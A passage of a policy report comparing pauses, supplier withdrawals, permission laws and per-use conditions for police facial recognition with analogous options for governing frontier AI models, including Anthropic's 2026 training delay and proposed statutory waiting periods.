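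A pause on training frontier models would be easier to monitor than a ban on using them. Millions of people use chatbots, and a detective can run a facial recognition search on a phone, but few companies can train a frontier model, and they need large computing clusters that are hard to hide.

Opponents argue that a pause would delay benefits such as better medical research. They also doubt that anyone can define what to pause. If the rule limited training computation, developers could look for more efficient training methods or use more computation when running the model, as Ansari's criticism of thresholds suggests. They might then advance very quickly when the pause ended.

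Displacement to other countries is the most serious objection. Suppose the leading developers pause for two years, while a rival abroad that is six months behind continues at the same speed. The rival will reach the dangerous ability six months after the leaders would have, so the pause delays it by only six months. In general, the delay is the length of the pause or the rival's lag, whichever is shorter. It would be longer if the rival had been learning from the leaders' work and slowed down without it, and shorter if the rival hired the leaders' staff or bought their unused chips.

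For the remaining eighteen months, the most capable models would come from a country outside the pause. San Francisco faced a milder version of this problem, because when its police asked Daly City for help, they got only one more search of one suspect. By contrast, a single developer that ignored a pause could develop a capability that then spread everywhere.

A national pause can give developers a little time for a specific job, such as securing their computers or finishing a test. A longer pause would need agreement among all the countries with developers close to the frontier, and a way to check compliance. It would also have to survive political changes. New Orleans reversed its ban within two years when homicides rose. Relins and Birks propose a pause on police use that would end when researchers had produced particular evidence and an independent body had accepted it. That condition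 is worth copying, because a government under pressure to end a pause early would at least have to say which of the required work it was prepared to leave undone.

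## Suppliers that withdraw or delay a product

A company can restrict a technology without a new law by refusing to sell it. IBM, Amazon and Microsoft announced limits on their facial recognition business within four days in June 2020, during the protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd.

### What each company promised

IBM acted first and went furthest. *IBM is exiting the face recognition business* (Axios, 2020) reported that on 8 June its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told members of Congress that the company no longer offered "general purpose" facial recognition or analysis software. (Here "general purpose" means that customers can put the software to whatever use they like. It does not refer to general-purpose AI models.) *IBM will no longer offer, develop, or research facial recognition technology* (Peters, 2020) reported that the company had also stopped developing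 and researching the technology. The promise covered every kind of customer and had no end date, but its wording left room for a system built for one client. In 2023 The Verge reported that IBM had signed a contract with the UK Home Office for a biometrics platform that included face matching.

Amazon made a narrower promise on 10 June, when it barred police from using its face recognition service, Rekognition, for one year. Groups that use it to find trafficking victims and missing children could keep using it, according to the company's statement in Input, a technology news site. Courthouse News reported that Amazon didn't answer when reporters asked whether the pause covered federal law enforcement. In May 2021 the company extended the pause indefinitely, according to the ACLU of Washington (2021).

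Microsoft followed on 11 June, when its president, Brad Smith, said it would not sell the technology to American police departments until there was a national law "grounded in human rights" (Vanian, 2020, *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police from using its facial-recognition*). The pledge did not cover police abroad or private companies. Congress still hasn't passed such a law.

In December 2018, before it had a product to withdraw, Google chose not to offer general-purpose face recognition through its cloud business until it had worked through "important technology and policy questions", according to Biometric Update. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, pointed out that Google didn't say what the questions were or whether it would eventually sell to police and armed forces.

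### Who supplied the police before and after

Microsoft wasn't supplying facial recognition software to any American police department when it promised not to sell it to them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft says it won’t sell facial recognition software to police* (2020). Google had no such service on sale. Neither company's decision took away a tool that police were using, nor did Facebook's 2021 shutdown of face recognition on its own social network.

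Amazon had police customers, and the ACLU (2020) said it had revealed the sales two years earlier. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, for instance, had used face recognition to compare a man in security camera footage with its old custody photographs. Any effect on deployment would show up among customers like this.

Most of the suppliers named in later police deployments, such as NEC, Cognitec, Idemia, Corsight and Clearview AI, were specialists that had made no such promise. These deployments don't show that specialists replaced the big three, because specialists were already selling to police before 2020 and Microsoft, at least, left no gap to fill.

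Supplier withdrawals probably had little effect on the total number of police face searches. If a supplier handles a share *s* of all searches, and a share *r* of those moves to other suppliers when it withdraws, the total falls by *s* × (1 − *r*). Microsoft handled no searches for American police, so its *s* was zero. As a hypothetical example, if Amazon had handled a tenth of searches and four-fifths of them had moved elsewhere, the total would have fallen by only 2%. To get real figures, someone would have to list the agencies that used Rekognition in May 2020 and find out what each was using a year later.

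A supplier's withdrawal changes deployment only if its buyers can't readily switch. Buyers of face recognition usually can, because NIST's rankings list many accurate alternatives. Smith said the three companies' moves would be less effective unless others made similar ones, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft won't sell facial recognition tech to police, echoing Amazon, and IBM*.

Switching suppliers is harder when facial recognition is built into another product. Axon, the largest American seller of police body cameras, publicly opposed facial recognition in 2019, according to Government Technology's *Microsoft Joins Rising Chorus Against Facial Recognition*. A police force that wanted its cameras to recognise faces live might have to replace all of them, a much bigger decision than changing search software. It could still export the footage and search it later with another company's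 product.

### The effect on laws and on the argument

The companies might have achieved more by influencing legislators than by denying police a product. Amazon said it hoped its one-year pause would give Congress time to write rules. Democrats in Congress had just proposed a police reform bill that would have limited federal use of face recognition and banned its use with body-worn cameras, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. The Next Web's *Microsoft’s pause on facial recognition sales could speed up federal rules* (2020) noted that Microsoft had been asking for a federal law since 2018.

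More than six years later there is no such law. Austin and New Orleans did restrict police use of facial recognition later in 2020, but San Francisco had already done so in 2019. The protests could explain both the 2020 laws and the companies' promises, so it's hard to give the companies much credit for those laws.

The suppliers may have had more influence on public opinion, since people are more likely to believe a warning about a product when it comes from a company that makes it. But others had objected first, including the ACLU, which had campaigned against Amazon's sales for two years, and some of Amazon's own employees. Advocacy groups called Amazon's one-year pause a "public relations stunt" (Thorbecke, 2020, *Advocacy groups call Amazon's 1-year ban on police use of facial recognition*). An ACLU lawyer welcomed the pause but wanted a complete ban.

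That disagreement matters because Microsoft's promise ends when a suitable law passes. The company could start selling to police under a law that permitted police use with conditions, but not under a ban. Such a supplier can sincerely ask for regulation and still have a commercial reason to prefer conditions to a ban.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Frontier developers can withhold a finished model from customers or delay making one. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic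 CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours a much longer slowdown, modelled the effect, and its median estimate is that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, though it thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

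Two or three days is only 5% to 7% of six weeks. The share is probably this small because Anthropic delayed one training run without stopping its research. Its staff can keep finding better methods during the six weeks and use them when the run begins.

Anthropic is also trying out a repeated delay. After training each model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The table gives projections of how far such waits would push back three milestones. The first two columns of results are Lifland's medians. The last column is from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), which uses the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress.

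| Wait after each new model | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

In these projections, a two-week wait before each new model slows AI progress more than a single six-week postponement, because it recurs with every model and slows the use of AI to build better AI. Research still continues during each wait, using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. These estimates all come from one group's forecasting model of a process that nobody has yet observed in full, and Lifland says the uncertainty is high. The ranking of the two measures is probably more reliable than the estimated number of days.

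The estimate of 2 to 3 days also leaves out how Anthropic uses the time. If better security stops someone from stealing the next model, the delay is worthwhile even if rivals reach the same abilities on schedule.

Outsiders can't easily check any of this. One commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and moved its computers to the next stage of work, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an insider would expose a sham. Outside evaluators with roughly an employee's access would be a better safeguard, because they could compare the delay with the company's earlier training plans. Anthropic has begun to admit such evaluators, according to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

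### The promise Anthropic dropped

Nine months before the delay, Anthropic had dropped a broader promise to pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach a dangerous level of capability and the required safeguards weren't ready. It made the promise in its first safety policy, in 2023, and removed it in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. Anthropic argues in the new version that if one developer pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer loses its chance to do safety research and influence the field.

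Under its new policy, Anthropic still promises to delay highly capable models in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can show that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will wait until it matches their precautions. These commitments don't cover the most worrying case, in which several companies are closely matched and at least one is careless. They also don't seem to have required the November delay, since Amodei says the American companies are closely matched now.

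In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund think the old promise was always weaker than it looked. A footnote let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent ones. The promise also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger a very expensive pause. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added regular public reports on risk. Williams and Freund conclude that it is better for Anthropic to be open about its constraints than to make a commitment it wouldn't have kept.

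That's a reasonable defence, but they also point out that a pause under the old policy would have been a credible warning to governments, and that a published report calling the risk unacceptable would attract less attention if the company carried on. Eleven other companies have adopted similar policies, and some may now weaken theirs. Anthropic (2026) lists slow government action among its reasons for the change, so it dropped the promise partly because the law the promise was meant to encourage hadn't arrived. Microsoft has also waited for a law, but it gave up much less because it had no American police customers to lose.

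### Few suppliers, close rivals

Withdrawing or delaying a product could matter more for the most capable AI models than it did for facial recognition, because so few companies can train them. If only one company has a model with some dangerous ability, its customers have no equivalent to switch to. If OpenAI had withheld the two models that beat the AI Security Institute's Zero Energy network, a criminal might not have found another that could do the same, though the institute had not yet tested other companies' models on it.

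A leader's restraint may also slow its followers. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) argues that if American companies slowed down, Chinese developers would have weaker models to steal or distil (train their own models on the outputs of). Amodei says that good practices also spread because job candidates tell the companies they turn down why they did so. The early safety policies are better evidence of this than his recruiting stories, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's. But publishing a policy costs a company much less than delaying a product, and Anthropic later dropped the part of its policy that could have required a delay.

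The opposing case starts from the small gaps between competing models. As with a national pause, if the leading company stops, the delay lasts little longer than its nearest rival's lag, and if any other company stops, there may be no delay at all. Amodei says Chinese models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind the American frontier. For everyday work the gaps matter even less. A police force that lost access to one chatbot could summarise witness statements with another, or with an open-weight model it had already downloaded.

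This second case is stronger for ordinary uses and for any delay longer than the leading developer's head start. The first is stronger when a developer briefly holds back a specific dangerous ability that nobody else has yet. Legislators should still be wary when a company says it can't slow down because of its rivals, since every developer can say the same and the argument would excuse almost any speed.

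Competitors could solve the problem by slowing down together, but Amodei (2026) warns in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. A statutory waiting period would bind every developer in a country at once, so none would lose ground to a domestic rival by complying, but it wouldn't bind developers abroad. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement.

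## Permitting a use by law: the European Union, the United Kingdom and China

A legislature can also allow facial recognition for some purposes and forbid it for the rest. The European Union wrote such a rule when few of its police forces had live facial recognition. In Britain, police used live facial recognition for years before the government promised a law specific to it. China's rules mainly affect businesses.

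### The EU's prohibition and its exceptions

The EU AI Act forbids police to use live facial recognition in public places unless it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- finding missing people or victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life or safety, or a terrorist attack that police have real grounds to foresee
- locating or identifying a suspect in one of 16 kinds of serious crime, such as murder, rape or armed robbery, if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years

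Police with a permitted purpose, such as looking for a kidnapped child at a railway station, must still meet several conditions. Their country must already have a law that allows this use. Without one, the full ban applies. The police force must assess how the system would affect people's fundamental rights and register it in an EU database. A judge, or an independent authority whose decisions bind the police, must then approve the search and limit its time, place and targets. In an emergency, police may start at once but must request approval within 24 hours. If the judge or authority refuses, the police must stop and delete the results. Liberty wants the UK to copy this emergency rule.

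The prohibition applies only to law enforcement. A shop that scans its customers has to comply with data protection law instead.

Police who search recordings face a looser rule. They must request approval, beforehand or within 48 hours, to look for a known suspect or a convicted person in stored footage. But they need no approval to identify a possible suspect for the first time from objective facts directly linked to the offence. A detective with a still from a burglary could search for the burglar's name under this exemption. In the United States, that kind of search led police to Christopher Gatlin, so the exemption covers one of the riskier uses.

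The rule on recordings also starts much later than the prohibition. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) gives the timetable as amended in 2026. The prohibition has applied since 2 February 2025, and general enforcement of the Act began on 2 August 2026. The amendments postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including the rule on recordings, to 2 December 2027, partly because the European standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards. They published the first standard in October 2026. Until the rule starts, data protection law and national rules govern searches of recordings, which are more common in the EU than live searches.

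### Hungary and Italy

In 2025 Hungary's parliament made it possible to ban Pride marches and let police use facial recognition to identify people who commit minor offences, including attending a banned march. Attending a banned march isn't one of the 16 serious crimes, so identifying marchers live would have broken the EU rule. But Hungarian police send still images to a state forensic institute, which arguably makes the searches retrospective. Campaigners said results could come back almost immediately. The EU Act treats short delays as real time to prevent this kind of evasion, but it doesn't set a limit in minutes. A very large crowd marched in Budapest that June, and police later said they wouldn't penalise people for attending, which left the legal question open.

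Italy shows more clearly what the EU rule can do. In March 2026, Italian police could use facial recognition only on recordings, according to the digital rights group Hermes Center (2026). The government then drafted a decree to permit live use and sent it to parliament on 24 June (Camera dei Deputati, *Atto del Governo n. 418*, 2026). In *AI Act all'italiana*, Padella (2026) warned that the decree's exceptions and weak controls could make the EU guarantees meaningless. His concerns included a plan to build databases of the faces of everyone at public events.

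On 30 July, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that facial recognition in public places was prohibited, but he declined to judge the Italian draft before he knew the details, according to Sarda News' *Riconoscimento facciale, Bruxelles* (2026). A parliamentary committee postponed its vote (Sky TG24's *Riconoscimento facciale, Ue* (2026)). The government approved a revised decree on 4 August.

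noze's *Italian AI Act decrees* (2026) describes the result as live identification only in exceptional cases, for limited periods and with a judicial authority's prior approval. The newspaper il Giornale's *Via libera del governo al decreto sul riconoscimento facciale* (2026) adds that police may record squares, stadiums and marches but can't run facial recognition on the footage until someone has committed an offence. They must delete it after seven days. They may use retrospective searches only to confirm the identity of someone they already suspect, which is stricter than the EU rule.

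Italy had switched on live facial recognition by 1 October (McConvey, 2026, *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition as EU calculates risk*). The EU's rule didn't prevent this, but it probably helped to narrow what police may do with the technology. The Commission doesn't deserve all the credit, because the opposition and Forza Italia, a governing party, had also resisted the draft.

### Bridges and the growth that followed

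Ed Bridges believed that South Wales Police had scanned his face while he was Christmas shopping in Cardiff in 2017 and again at a protest the next year. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal in London ruled for him on three of his five grounds:

- Officers had too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras, so the interference with his private life had no adequate basis in law.
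- The force's data protection assessment was deficient, because it wrongly assumed that there was no such interference.
- The force hadn't taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex, as its equality duty required.

Bridges lost on proportionality because the judges accepted that the benefits of the two deployments outweighed their small effect on him. They found that the force hadn't properly checked the software for bias, but did not find that the software was biased.

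Police could therefore continue once they had written clearer policies and tested the software. The College of Policing, which sets professional standards, published national guidance in 2022, but Parliament passed no law specific to facial recognition. *Home Office launches consultation on legal framework*, by the technology trade association techUK, describes the legal basis as a mixture of common law powers and data protection, human rights and equality legislation that both police and the public find hard to understand.

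Police use of live facial recognition grew under these arrangements. In 2020, most of it was by two forces, South Wales Police and the Metropolitan Police. By March 2026, 13 forces had the technology. *UK sets rules for live facial recognition in immigration enforcement* (McConvey, 2026) describes its subsequent extension to immigration officers, with rules on watchlists, accuracy and cooperation with police. Big Brother Watch complains in its *Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026) that the technology spread through police forces and businesses without any specific legislation. Liberty argues that the safeguards should have been in place before the cameras reached high streets.

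### The law the British government now promises

The UK government consulted on a new law from 4 December 2025 to 12 February 2026. In a ministerial statement in Parallel Parliament's *Biometrics, Facial Recognition and Similar Technologies in Law Enforcement* (2025), it called facial recognition powerful and effective and said it wanted "to support its adoption with a clearer legal framework".

Respondents disagreed about whether the law should permit use by default. Statewatch wanted to prohibit most uses and restrict the rest to very specific circumstances (*Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework*). The data protection regulator supported responsible police use, provided that data protection law stayed central (ICO's *Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026)). The legal reform group JUSTICE (2026) wanted the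 law to define tools by their purpose and function rather than name technologies, and to cover every public body that enforces the law, including the tax authority.

In *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), the government's response of 4 November, the Home Office promises a statute that would give police and other public bodies specific powers and duties. A single new watchdog would take over the work of several existing overseers. The Home Office says police would use facial recognition only when officers believe wanted people could be in the area. Any system would need independent testing for bias by age, gender and race. Police and businesses such as shops would have separate statutory codes.

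The most important difference from the EU rule is when someone outside the police gets to decide. In the EU, a judge normally approves a live search before it starts. The British watchdog could ask a court for an injunction, but only in extreme cases and after a force had failed to comply. An injunction is a suitable remedy against a force that repeatedly ignores the rules, but it would come too late for someone officers had already stopped.

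It also isn't clear who would count as wanted. The Home Office praises the use of the technology at the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, where police stopped 86 registered sex offenders and arrested 7 of them for breaching orders or notification rules. Checking on registered offenders may be worthwhile, but it's a different purpose from finding wanted people, and the law will need to state whether it is allowed.

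The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, William Webster, who oversees this area now, welcomed the plan but listed seven questions that it leaves open (Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026)):

- Which controls will be in the statute itself, and which in the code of practice?
- How will the law measure necessity and proportionality?
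- Who will decide whether a particular use works and is acceptable?
- What will meaningful oversight look like in practice?
- How will national technical and operational standards emerge?
- How will anyone enforce the rules against businesses?
- Will the watchdog have enough resources?

The growth of facial recognition use depends most on who decides whether a use works and is acceptable. If each police force decides for itself, the law will mostly give existing practice a firmer legal basis. But if the watchdog has to agree first, it could stop a bad use before it spreads. Webster has seen live deployments differ between forces, so letting them decide would probably produce uneven standards.

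### Why the Croydon figures don't show cause

The government's main evidence of benefit comes from a pilot of fixed cameras in Croydon. The Home Office says the pilot led to 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026. The Metropolitan Police reported that crime in the area fell by 10.5% compared with the previous year, and that offences linked to violence against women and girls fell by 21%.

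The arrests are reasonable evidence that the cameras helped officers find people, though police might have caught some of them anyway. The fall in crime is much weaker evidence for the cameras, because the figures include no comparison area. A wider fall in crime or an unusually bad year beforehand might explain the change, as with Project NOLA's claims about New Orleans. Some offenders may also have moved a few streets away. Officers had to be nearby to respond to alerts, and their presence could have deterred crime even with the cameras off.

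To separate the effect of the cameras from that of the officers, police would have to send the same number of officers to similar places without cameras. They would also need to check whether crime had risen in neighbouring areas.

### China's measures and the Russian case

China's internet regulator and its Ministry of Public Security issued national measures on facial recognition in March 2025, which took effect on 1 June. They apply to organisations that process face data, such as hotels, employers and the managers of housing estates. An organisation must have a specific purpose and a real need, and must assess the effects on people's privacy beforehand. It can't make face recognition the only option if another method would achieve the same purpose. Once it stores face data on 100,000 people, it must register with the authorities.

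The measures ban face recognition equipment in hotel rooms, toilets and changing rooms. In public places, organisations may install it only where public security requires it, and they must put up signs. The public security condition gives the state wide discretion, and other laws govern most police surveillance. Residents can refuse a face scanner at the entrance to their building but can't opt out of police cameras in the street. The measures also exempt research and the training of algorithms. They may reduce unnecessary scanning by businesses, but they are weak evidence about whether permission rules restrain police.

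In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights considered a case in which police faced few legal limits. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a detained protester. Police found pictures of the journey online, identified him and arrested him in the metro a week later. A Russian court fined him for failing to give notice of his demonstration. The European Court ruled unanimously that Russia had violated his rights to private life and free expression.

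Russian law didn't require police to record their use of facial recognition, so Glukhin couldn't easily prove they had used it on him. The judges inferred that they had, partly from how quickly police had found him. The judges required detailed rules and strong safeguards for police use of the technology, especially live use, but didn't rule it out. Russia had left the Council of Europe, the body behind the court, in 2022, so the ruling was unlikely to change practice in Moscow. It matters more for the remaining members, including the United Kingdom, Italy and Hungary.

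### Did permission reduce use?

In Britain, rules permitting facial recognition changed how police used it but did not make them use it less. After *Bridges*, forces had to decide who belonged on a watchlist and check their software for bias, and the use of live facial recognition then spread. Clearer rules may have helped it spread, since following an approved policy reduces a police chief's legal risk. The government now gives wider adoption as a reason to legislate. A director of techUK, which represents suppliers, also told the Home Office that regulation would be crucial to maintaining public support in the long term.

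The EU's rule probably reduced live use for a time, because police had to wait for a national law. British police could start under their general powers without waiting for Parliament to legislate. But this comparison isn't conclusive, since many European police forces were already cautious about live cameras before the Act. Italy also shows that a government that wants to deploy the technology can use the exceptions to a ban to do so.

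If police are going to use facial recognition to search for kidnapped children, it is better that a judge sets limits on the search, so legitimising a use isn't necessarily a failure. It is a failure when the rules make a practice respectable without stopping its harmful uses. The EU AI Act requires countries to report their live searches to the Commission every year, which should eventually show how often police use the exceptions and how often judges refuse permission.

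### Permission for frontier models

Neither the EU nor the United States requires companies to get a licence before releasing a frontier model. China comes closer. Since 2023, companies there have had to pass a security assessment and register public chatbots with regulators.

In the EU, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has reached or will reach the computing threshold for systemic risk. It must then assess and reduce the risks, which include cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). It may release the model without waiting for approval. The Commission's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when its enforcement powers began (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026).

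Developers also lack an official standard for general-purpose models, and only official standards create a legal presumption that a developer has met its duties. The European Parliament notes that the Commission hadn't requested any such standards by October 2026. The Commission points developers to the Code of Practice instead, which doesn't create that presumption.

The American arrangement is formally voluntary and gives the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. But the government has some of the power of a licensing authority, since its June export control directive kept foreign users from using two Anthropic models for 19 days.

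In *Bridges*, the court found that police had too much discretion over whom to look for and where. The same objection applies here, because American developers have no published framework setting out which test results would lead officials to block a model. Officials may have to act quickly on secret information, and publishing every detail of a test could help attackers. But they could publish the grounds for a decision, who makes it and how to appeal while keeping the test questions secret.

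Amodei's November 2026 proposals would turn some of this into law. Developers of frontier models would have to observe the waiting period of 60 to 90 days, assess risks, accept outside testing and admit evaluators to their offices. The government could block dangerous training. According to Axios, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that leading companies would use regulation to protect themselves from competitors.

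Sacks's worry is reasonable, because Anthropic can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than a newcomer can, and established companies would have the most influence over the tests. But a rule limited to frontier models wouldn't apply to a start-up until it had trained one, which already costs a great deal. The waiting period would also burden the leading companies most. A legislature could reduce the risk of capture by having a public body write the tests and pay for them. Anthropic's support isn't a good reason to reject the plan, just as techUK's support isn't a good reason to reject the British law.

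### What a permit can specify without a purpose

A permit for a live facial recognition search can specify the person sought, the place and the reason. A frontier model has too many uses for a permit to specify each one, but the permit could set other limits. The table compares the EU's rule for live searches with a possible permit for a model.

| Question | Live face search under the EU rule | Possible permit for a frontier model |
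|---|---|---|
| What for? | One of three listed purposes | Any lawful use, except dangerous tasks that the safeguards must block |
| Who may use it? | The police force that applied | The public, vetted customers or only the developer's staff |
| Where? | A limited area | The developer's own servers, or anywhere if it may release the weights |
| For how long? | A limited period | Until the model, its tools or its safeguards change substantially |
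| What ends it early? | A refusal after an emergency start | A failed test, a serious incident or theft of the weights |

For GPT-6.2 Astra, which broke into the British government's hardened test network, a permit could allow public access with the cyber safeguards on. It could limit a version with fewer safeguards to vetted security firms and require OpenAI to keep the weights on secure servers. The regulator wouldn't have to predict every request customers might make. The June export control was partly similar because it restricted who could use the models instead of what they could use them for.

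A permit for a general-purpose model can't easily include the EU's test of necessity, because whether a model is necessary depends on what someone wants to do with it. In the case of facial recognition, a judge can ask whether police need cameras at a station to find a particular child. A regulator permitting a general-purpose model would have to decide how much danger to accept in exchange for all its uses together, which is a political judgement as much as a technical one.

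A permit for the model also wouldn't settle whether police should use it to summarise witness statements. That needs a separate rule about the use, closer to what JUSTICE recommends. A legislature could copy the EU's default for live facial recognition and bar police from giving a general-purpose model certain tasks until a law names the task and who must approve it. Britain's experience suggests that the timing of such a law matters, since the cameras had already spread by the time the government promised one.

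## Conditions on each use and review by a person

A law that permits facial recognition still leaves police to decide how to run each search and what to do with the result. Departments and courts have therefore added conditions that limit which searches officers may run or require a person to check the match before anyone acts on it.

### Which mistake each condition targets

Most of the conditions below appear in Detroit's police rules or in British practice.

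| Condition | What it requires | Mistake it targets |
|---|---|---|
| Match threshold | The software reports only faces above a set similarity score | Proposing a stranger |
| Offence type | Police search only over serious crimes | Exposing people to a false match over something minor |
| Image quality | Staff reject blurred or partly hidden faces | Searching with a picture that shows too little of the face |
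| Watchlist or gallery limits | Police include only people they have grounds to include, and delete old pictures on time | Implicating someone whose picture shouldn't be there |
| Trained reviewer | An examiner compares the two faces | Accepting a lookalike |
| Match as a lead only | Officers can't treat the match as an identification | Arresting someone because the software named them |
| Independent corroboration | Officers find evidence that doesn't depend on the suspect's face | Arresting a lookalike who also fooled the reviewer and the witness |

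Officers can follow the rule about leads and still have no independent evidence. A detective might take a match as a lead, put the person's photograph in a lineup and count the witness's choice as confirmation. But the software picked that person for looking like the culprit, so an honest witness may well pick the same face. A Maryland law passed in 2024 requires additional, independently obtained evidence, and the ACLU of Maryland urged the state police to make clear that a photo lineup doesn't qualify.

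### Robert Williams and the Detroit settlement

In 2018 someone stole watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. Police ran a face search on blurry surveillance pictures, and the software wrongly suggested Robert Williams as a match. In January 2020 officers arrested him at home in front of his wife and young daughters and held him for 30 hours, according to Metro Times. Williams sued in April 2021. The ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit* says the lawsuit accused the detective of misleading the magistrate by leaving facts out of the warrant application, and alleged that the city had no policy on face recognition.

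Detroit agreed to pay Williams $300,000 and change its rules, as reported by White (2024), in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*. The full terms are in the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024):

- Police may search only when investigating robbery, sexual assault, aggravated assault, homicide or first-degree home invasion.
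- Staff must reject unsuitable pictures, and nobody may run face recognition on live or recorded video, though a still from a video is allowed.
- Two examiners and a supervisor must sign off on a lead, and two commanding officers must approve any arrest that follows from it.
- A match plus a lineup is not enough for an arrest. Officers need further reliable evidence, such as DNA or phone location data.
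- Before a photo lineup, a supervisor must confirm that other evidence links the suspect to the crime. The witness must have seen the culprit in person, and the officer showing the photographs must not know which one is the suspect.
- Any warrant request must include the report on the face search, which has to show the original picture, any edits and any features that make the result less reliable.

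The settlement also required an audit of arrests and warrants from February 2017 to August 2023 that followed a face recognition lead. If the auditors found an arrest or warrant that lacked independent evidence, the police had to tell the prosecutor.

The limit on offences would by itself have protected Williams, because shoplifting isn't on the list, but not Porcha Woodruff, whom Detroit police held for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant. Carjacking counts as robbery, so officers could still have run that search. The requirement for other evidence might have prevented her arrest, since surveillance footage showed that the suspect wasn't pregnant.

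Detroit's rules are harder to ignore than San Francisco's ban, which the city's police broke without penalty. Any violation in Detroit counts as major misconduct, and the stated penalty is dismissal. The court can enforce the settlement until June 2028, and the department may not weaken the new protections before then.

To find out whether the rules changed deployment, an evaluator would need the number of searches, leads and arrests before and after. The department must now report its searches and leads to the city's Board of Police Commissioners every week, and its log of requests goes back to February 2017. Police had already changed their search and lineup rules after Woodruff's arrest, according to MIRS News' *Detroit Police Settle Facial Recognition Lawsuit*, so a comparison of the periods before and after the June 2024 settlement would miss some of the effect. The evaluator should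 also count arrests separately from searches, because the limit on offences reduces searches, while the corroboration requirement should reduce arrests per lead.

### How many wrongful arrests

The Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States as of March 2026, mostly of Black people. Detroit police made three of the known arrests, all of Black people, according to the ACLU of Michigan.

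Nine is small beside the 2,878 arrests that New York police alone attributed to face recognition in their first five years of using it, but it includes only the mistakes that became public. The true number is probably higher, though nobody can say by how much. Someone who never learns that police used the software can't blame it, and even someone who does learn may need years to prove the error, as Christopher Gatlin did.

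Missing corroboration is a recurring problem in these cases. Police arrested Gatlin without corroborating evidence, and in other cases officers' suggestive remarks prompted witnesses to confirm the software's match. A stricter threshold wouldn't have prevented either mistake.

Writing for EFF, Guariglia (2025) goes further in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*, arguing that police can't be trusted with the technology and that it is too dangerous even when it is accurate. Conditions on use could address the concern about trust only if officers followed them even when that is inconvenient, and they can't address the objection to accurate surveillance.

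### The British threshold that lasted a month

British police search the custody photographs in the Police National Database about 25,000 times a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The database held about 19 million of them by late 2025. The Home Office commissioned a test of its search software, made by Cognitec, and the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives the results.

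The laboratory reused the faces from its 2022 police test, with pictures of 401 volunteers and a gallery of about 180,000 photographs. It ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the gallery and 3,914 for people who weren't. In the table, the detection rate comes from the searches for people in the gallery. The other columns show how often a search for someone not in the gallery returned someone else's photograph.

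| Threshold | Detection rate | False matches, Asian people | False matches, Black people | False matches, white people | False matches, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.04% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 2.4% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 11.6% | 71.6% |

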